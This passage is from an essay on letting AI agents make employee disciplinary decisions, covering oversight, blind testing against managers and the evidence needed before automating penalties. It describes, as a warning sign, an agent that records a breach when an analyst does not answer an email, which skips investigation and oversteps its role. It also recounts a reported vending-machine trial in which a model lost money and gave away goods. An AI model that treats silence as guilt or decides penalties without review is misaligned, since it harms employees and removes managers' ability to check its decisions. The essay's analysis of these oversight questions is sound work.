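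Another warning sign is an agent that treats silence as an admission. Closing an idle account when nobody responds is harmless, since the account holder probably isn't using it. But in a submission quoted in barnoldlaw (2022), Economic Justice Australia said that income matching should only be a "starting point" for investigation by an officer. An agent that emails an analyst about a suspicious download, gets no reply and records a breach has skipped that investigation.

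Small penalties can also add up. An automatic warning for leaving a file in the wrong folder is trivial, but if three warnings lead to dismissal, the agent has in effect decided most of the case before a manager sees it. The manager would need to be able to reopen all three warnings.

### What evidence would move the line

*Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) proposes giving agents more independence in stages, from assistants to systems that people govern only through policy. It argues that an organisation should reduce human involvement only when it has measured an improvement. The paper is conceptual and sets no threshold, so the company has to choose its own.

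A useful test would give the same past cases to the agent and to managers, and have independent reviewers judge both sets of decisions without knowing who made which. To pass, the agent should have to do at least as well as the managers, with no group of employees faring worse under it. The test should include cases where the right decision is to refuse to apply the rule, because an agent could match the managers on every ordinary case and still enforce a scheme like Robodebt.

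Such a test needs many cases. If reviewers check *n* randomly chosen decisions and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (at 95% confidence). Showing that the agent is wrong less than once in 1,000 decisions therefore takes about 3,000 checked decisions with no errors. At 240 suspected breaches a year, the company would need over twelve years to reach that number, and it would have replaced the model several times by then. It could show an error rate below 1% in about 15 months. It could collect 3,000 decisions on closing idle accounts in a year and a half. So evidence accumulates fastest for the routine decisions that matter least, and permanent penalties may be too rare for anyone to justify automating them this way.

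An agent that does well in one place may also do badly in another. Gardhouse and colleagues describe how Anthropic let its model Claude run a small vending machine business. After a poor first attempt, an improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. An agent that has handled breaches well in the sales department would need a new trial before it judged the repair staff, who may have different reasons for opening patient files.

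Tests could also show that people perform poorly. If managers approve most of the wrongful dismissals planted as test cases, their review gives employees little protection, and the company should either change how managers review cases or stop claiming that managers make the decision.

Part of the disagreement is about whether people are owed a hearing from another person. An analyst might accept that the agent makes fewer mistakes than her manager and still think it wrong to lose her job without another person having listened to her. For minor penalties, the company could let her choose between an immediate decision by the agent and a manager's decision within two days. She would have a real choice only if she kept her pay and most of her access while she waited.
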